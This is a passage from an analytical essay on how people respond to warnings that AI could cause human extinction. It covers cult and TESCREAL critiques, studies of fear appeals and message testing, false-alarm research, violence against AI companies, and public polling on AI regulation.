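A critic can't consistently call the same person's warning both a hoax and a cult belief, because the first implies that the person is lying and the second that the person believes it too strongly. The two charges can be made about different people, and Andreessen mostly avoids the contradiction by dividing doomers into those who are paid and those who are devout. As evidence that the devout ones belong to a cult, he says that this is "obvious to everyone in the Bay Area" and that California has had many cults before.

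Andreessen also quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will soon transform the world, and adds AI to it in brackets. The first part fits well, since AI is supposed to change everything, but the definition ends with a purified world in which the believers are rewarded. The people Andreessen has in mind expect to die with everyone else, so he has to write "AI bans" for the purified world and suggests that the reward is for others to at least admit the believers were right. These substitutes would also describe the hopes of anyone who campaigns for a law.

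A broader definition gives the comparison with a cult even less support. An essay for the Social Science Research Council discusses AI doomers alongside the historian Frederic Baumgartner's description of millennialism as belief in a coming transformation that will change all things. That description applies equally to investors who expect AI to remake the economy, and perhaps to Trump, who called AI "the next Industrial Revolution, or Internet" and expects it to be even larger.

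Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular books by robotics and AI researchers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, believers live in a corrupt world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to enter it in new and better bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in the books. The researchers saw ignorance and the mortal body as evils to escape, expected intelligent machines to take over the future, and hoped to live for ever by copying their minds into computers.

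Geraci's quotations are good evidence of what these writers hoped for. But most of them, including Moravec and Kurzweil, looked forward to the machines, though Hugo de Garis predicted that a war over whether to build them would kill billions. Geraci's pattern therefore fits Bostrom's patient, who hopes for another 1,400 years of life, better than it fits Hinton or Krueger.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres connect the hope for AGI with the fear of it in a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements with overlapping members, donors and ideas. The paper traces the wish to build AGI back through these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised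 the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and its doomers have "common origins". Both groups expect AGI to determine humanity's future, and they disagree mainly about how likely it is to go wrong.

The history supports this for some of the best-known risk advocates. Yudkowsky first set up his institute to hasten superintelligence, and Bostrom has written at length about the wonders it might bring. Even the idea of an elect, a chosen few who save the rest, has some basis, but it fits the people building AI better than those who want a ban, since some of the builders trust nobody else to act responsibly. Hinton is much harder to fit into the bundle, as are most of the researchers who told AI Impacts that they saw at least a 10% chance of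 catastrophe.

Risk advocates also differ from most apocalyptic believers, such as Christians who expect the Last Judgment, in wanting to prevent the end they warn about, for example by campaigning for a treaty.

Whether a group is a cult depends on how it treats its members, for instance whether a leader controls their lives and punishes those who leave. The writer Ozy Brennan, who knows the rationalist community from inside, acknowledged in the magazine Asterisk in 2025 that a few small groups on its edges have behaved like this. That is serious for the people involved, but it is little evidence about the thousands of others who have read the same arguments.

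### What the origin of a belief can show

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of ideas about chemistry, but experiments have confirmed that benzene has a ring.

The peak-oil writer Toby Hemenway compared his own movement to religion without committing the fallacy. In *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (2010), he argued that Western culture has taught people for more than two thousand years to expect destruction, the survival of a few and a new beginning. He found the same expectations in peak-oil writing, including the hope of returning to a garden. But he added that "the apocalypts may be right this time", because people tend to turn to such stories when they have good reason to feel threatened.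 One of his examples is the fight over slavery in the United States, in which both sides used the language of the end times. They were right to expect a disaster, since the Civil War killed more than 600,000 people.

The same applies to the eugenics in Gebru and Torres's history. If transhumanism grew out of eugenics, that is a reason to ask whose lives transhumanists value when they describe a wonderful future, but it doesn't show whether people could control a superintelligence. Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on this history, that engineers can't properly test a system for safety when nobody has defined what it is for. Anyone who accepts this has a reason not to build AGI, so on that question Gebru and Torres are close to the campaigners whose outlook they reject.

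Where a belief came from matters more when people can't check the argument themselves and rely on somebody else's judgment. Suppose an expert who studies AI independently is twice as likely to end up worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. If ten such experts are all worried, an onlooker who started at even odds should move to 1,024 to 1 (2^10 to 1). But if nine of them are worried only because they trust the tenth, the odds should be 2 to 1. Real experts fall somewhere in between, since they read each other's work but also think for themselves.

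Selection can mislead an onlooker even when everybody thinks independently. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear the argument that superintelligence will cause human extinction, 50 find it convincing, and only those 50 go to work on preventing it. Everyone in their field will then be worried, although 95% of the people who considered the argument rejected it. Selection has the opposite effect at companies that build AI or the chips for it. When employees resign because they are afraid, as Coxon and O'Callahan did, the remaining staff are less worried on average.

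Social pressure makes the problem worse, and it was common on the peak-oil forums. When Hemenway suggested that the end of cheap oil might bring only unemployment and hardship, hundreds of readers wrote to tell him he was naive. Readers of Peak Oil Debunked complained that one forum shouted down and banned people who disagreed, though one of them admitted that his own ban was for a personal attack. Doctor Doom noted that many of the prophets "simply cite each other". In 2023, a Techdirt reader made the same complaint about Altman, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

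The community around Yudkowsky is small enough that friendships and jobs could be influencing its members' views, which is a good reason not to count their p(doom) figures as independent evidence. But the fear of AI did not start there. Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", long before anyone could have gained friends or a salary by saying so. He was referring to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, so critics who say the idea comes from fiction are also partly right.

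Doctor Doom left the doomers only after checking their arguments. The doomers had ruled out wind, nuclear power, coal and biofuels one at a time because none of these could replace oil alone, and had not asked whether several could do it together. They also assumed that anything made with oil today would always need oil. After finding such mistakes, Doctor Doom decided that the whole outlook was dogma. The ex-doomer still thought then that oil production was at or very near its peak, but the world now produces considerably more oil than it did in 2006.

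## What warnings of extinction do to those who hear them

Doctor Doom's "black despair" came from a forecast that was badly wrong, but a correct forecast could just as easily have caused it. Some critics of the risk advocates similarly complain that, whether or not the danger is real, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, scares people to no purpose, and may drive a few of them to violence.

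### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept two days after Amodei called for pacing, Lennard (2026) argued that warning of extinction conveniently lets tech executives avoid dealing with the harm people already know AI does, whether or not the executives are sincere. She found the timing suspicious because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and other harms they could already see.

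Her complaint is about what executives gain. Since 2023, many critics have claimed more broadly that discussing extinction draws attention away from biased software and surveillance. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the steps of this argument and questions the links between them. If warnings of extinction spread while money pours into AI, the warnings may have attracted the money, but ChatGPT may equally have caused both. Even if the warnings did attract money, that wouldn't show that they led anybody to neglect present harms.

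Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants saw five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, each with the opening of a news story. Others saw headlines about harm AI already does or about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

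The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
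| They would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result fits the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the likelihood that some results would look significant by chance. After the correction, the −0.42 just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The results of that experiment are consistent with a drop of about 0.2 points at most. One look at frightening headlines therefore probably doesn't make people much less worried about present harms.

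But someone can give a high concern rating to both extinction and biased hiring software, while a senator can't spend the same afternoon on both. The participants also saw the headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas the public has been reading such headlines for years. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a risk advocate's reply to the critics, nevertheless cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention.

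Governments and donors continued to address AI's present harms after the extinction warnings of 2023, which suggests that the warnings did not greatly distract from those harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Its 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias also rose after the spring of 2023. When searches about extinction rose, searches about copyright tended to fall a little and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise a little. For most other topics, any link was too weak to distinguish from chance.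 However, at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects connected with catastrophe.

None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in almost every AI subject grew after ChatGPT, and grants for work on bias might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might also have grown more slowly, since the warnings may have made donors nervous about AI in general.

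It also does not test Lennard's own point. An executive who is asked about a data centre's water use and answers by talking about the fate of humanity has changed the subject, whatever the public goes on worrying about. If this is a strategy, though, it was not working very well even before September. In February and March 2026, after three years of warnings, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American citizens found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Such opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of planned construction in the first quarter of the year, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety.

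### Fear and something to do about it

Forlini complained that Coxon had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. He urged his fellow researchers to think about what they were building, but in his posts he proposed no new law and named no project that a regulator could stop.

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. According to one influential theory, the extended parallel process model, frightened people consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they doubt either, they try to manage their fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated. If this is right, a warning without a remedy may do nothing or even backfire.

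*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of studies that compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The studies covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect. A typical person who received the frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. When the message also said that the recommended action works or that people can carry it out, the effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 67%.

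Messages without such a statement were less effective, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Fear worked better for single acts, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits people have to keep up. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the analysis, cautioned in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the studies compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. She advised against relying on fear alone.

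Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined two kinds of reassurance separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the remedy works, but telling people that they could carry it out made no measurable difference.

Risk advocates can easily tell people how to write to a senator, but they can't honestly promise that it will help. Unlike a tetanus vaccine, which protects the person who gets it, a letter about AI protects nobody unless many other people write, the senator listens, and the law passes and works. Much of the research on fear appeals concerns health, so it offers little evidence about how people respond when the remedy is an international treaty.

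### Tests of messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about AI directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

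The test ranks messages against each other, so a theme that comes last may still persuade people. Participants also didn't have to sign or do anything. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups and a communications agency, and the result supports their recommended strategy of talking to people about harms close to their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death and so tend to dismiss a message like "everyone dies". The older research gives this little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 studies, 89 of which used messages that mentioned death, and none of the three predictions they drew from the theory held up. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that extinction by AI is too abstract for people to connect with their own lives,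 and that explanation doesn't have this problem.

A randomised trial from March 2026 had a similar result and a stronger design. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so their willingness was not entirely hypothetical.

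The essay reports the same gap outside the laboratory. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. These figures aren't directly comparable, because signing a petition takes a minute and going to a protest takes most of a day.

Campaigners may be able to use both kinds of message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. It recommends starting with jobs, children and data centres, moving on to the attack on Hugging Face, and mentioning catastrophe last. However, focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no effect sizes for this order.

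The best emotion to appeal to may also depend on the aim. In an earlier experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about extinction raised people's estimates of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful message did more to raise support for regulation in general, partly because it convinced people that regulation could work. This agrees with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding about remedies.

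A longer discussion can change people's beliefs too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered objections for much longer. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The study had no control group, Soares co-wrote it, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with him. The surveys covered only beliefs, not distress or action.

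### Repeated alarms

People who heed a warning may ignore the next one if nothing happens. American tornado warnings are useful for studying this, because about three in four are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004. They found that a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people, and injured between 14% and 32% more, where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues interviewed about 800 people and reported in 2015 that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. People's impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate.

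JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found in 2019 that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter have the most reliable measure, since deaths don't depend on anyone's memory, but they couldn't observe why people died. None of the three studies was an experiment, so places with many false alarms may differ in other ways. Repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but how much is uncertain.

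Even if false alarms do make people less likely to respond, it doesn't follow that forecasters should keep quiet. Suppose 80% of people take shelter at first, and each false alarm lowers that by two points. After nine false alarms, 62% will still take shelter from a real tornado. If forecasters could have avoided the false alarms only by missing the real tornado too, the warnings were worth it. Risk advocates have less room for error, because a family that shelters unnecessarily loses half an hour, while an unnecessary moratorium would do far more harm. A tornado warning also expires within the hour, whereas someone who heard in 2023 that AI might cause extinction still doesn't know whether that was a false alarm.

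### Advice from people who don't follow it

Listeners also judge a warning by what the speaker does. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online experiments in which people read a climate researcher's advice on saving energy, for instance by flying less. The experimenters randomly varied how they described the researcher's own carbon footprint. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility, and people who read about it were less willing to cut their own energy use. This held whether or not participants thought climate change was important. The experiments measured only what people said they intended to do.

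In a 2019 follow-up, Attari and her colleagues found that a large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies a speaker recommended. Speakers who had since cut their footprint regained much of their credibility. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied actual behaviour in a campaign for household solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteers who had installed panels through the campaign recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. Those who installed panels may simply have been keener, and so better recruiters, but follow-up experiments suggested that people took a volunteer's own panels as a sign of real belief.

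These results apply only loosely to AI executives. A scientist who flies to a conference adds almost nothing to global warming, while the head of a frontier developer may add a good deal to the danger he describes, so listeners could judge him more harshly. But the scientist asks other people to do something she doesn't do herself, whereas Amodei asks Congress to restrict every developer, including his own company, and some listeners may take that as a sign of honesty. The 2019 result still suggests that his proposals would be more popular if Anthropic visibly gave something up, as Coxon did when he left his shares behind.

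People also judge sincerity by how someone behaves. Wennerberg thinks safety researchers sound too calm to be believed. He writes that if he expected a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind. He says nobody would accuse members of the protest group Stop AI of insincerity, since police have arrested some of them for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates and some lived in homeless shelters so that they could campaign. He may be right about how people react, but by this standard risk advocates can prove their sincerity only by breaking down, and people in that state can do little to prevent a catastrophe.

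### Despair and violence

The evidence that warnings of extinction cause despair is mostly anecdotal. Huang thinks such talk may scare young people away from college, and in 2025 Forbes described a student who had left MIT because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. But she took a job at an AI safety nonprofit, where she could act on her fear.

The clearest case of violence came on April 10, 2026, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors say he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. A court has yet to test these allegations, but if they are true, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive. PauseAI, whose online chat server the man had used, condemned the attack.

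In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had alerted the police. He disappeared before anyone could establish what he intended.

Other cases have less to do with extinction. In the same week as the attack on Altman's house, somebody fired at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre. The shooter left a note opposing data centres. Police have linked several deaths between 2022 and 2025 to the Zizians, a small group, some of whose members had once spent time among people worried about AI. The dead include a landlord in a dispute with members over unpaid rent and a Border Patrol agent shot during a traffic stop. Neither death has an obvious connection with AI.

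Violence doesn't follow logically from warnings of extinction, though some critics argue that if a few people are about to kill everyone, stopping them by force would be self-defence. Violence would help only if it lowered the risk, and a high p(doom) is not evidence that it would. An attack on one researcher or one office might delay one company by a few weeks while the others carried on. It would also make companies more secretive and lawmakers less willing to listen to campaigners. As an invented example, suppose a treaty would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. If the delay from an attack lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, but the attack makes the treaty one percentage point less likely, the lost chance of a treaty adds 0.1 points, so the attack does ten times as much harm as good. If p(doom) were higher and the treaty would still halve it, the attack would do even more harm. Most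 people would also reject murder based on a forecast, even if the calculation favoured it.

Some historical evidence supports this. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s won votes for the Democrats in nearby counties, while violent protests in 1968 probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

Stop AI and PauseAI both commit their members to non-violence. Yudkowsky's position has caused more argument, because he wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He says he meant states enforcing a treaty whose terms everyone would know in advance, and that violence by individuals would not stop AI. His proposal can fairly be called dangerous, since bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. But supporting it does not mean encouraging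 private citizens to attack AI companies, just as supporting the police does not mean encouraging vigilantism.

### What the public says

Well before September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they wanted AI kept in check. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 voters about that year's one-sentence statement on extinction, which said the world should give reducing the risk from AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates asked the same question in 2024. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

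Groups that campaign for stricter rules have found similar majorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of adults want an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% support "slow, heavily regulated" development. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults must have supported both. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want "a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems", with little difference between the parties.

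Poll support for AI safety measures depends a good deal on wording. Support for government oversight in the AI Policy Institute's poll ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the pollsters described it. In 2023, support for a pause on AI research ran from 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls but was about 51% in another survey that described the pause more neutrally. People also tend to agree when a question only asks whether they agree with a safety measure. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) used forced choices, which are more informative, and found that voters preferred a required review of the most capable models to a voluntary one by nearly three to one.

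People can support a rule without caring much about it. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. It is also unclear whether the public has become more worried about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern has held steady at about 60%, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the same foundation for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The most likely explanation is that the two sources' figures come from different questions.

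After Coxon's resignation, Zvi cited a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Gallup had found a similar figure, 80%, a year earlier, so the result may not be due to the September warnings. But the polls asked different questions, so the similar figures don't prove that opinion stayed the same. A pollster would have to repeat an old question word for word to find out whether it changed.

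Coxon may have changed how much people care about AI more than what they want done about it. Forlini writes that his was the first AI warning to come up in her group chat with other reporters, none of whom cover technology. That is only one group of friends. But support for rules was already so high that it had less room to rise than how much people care about AI.
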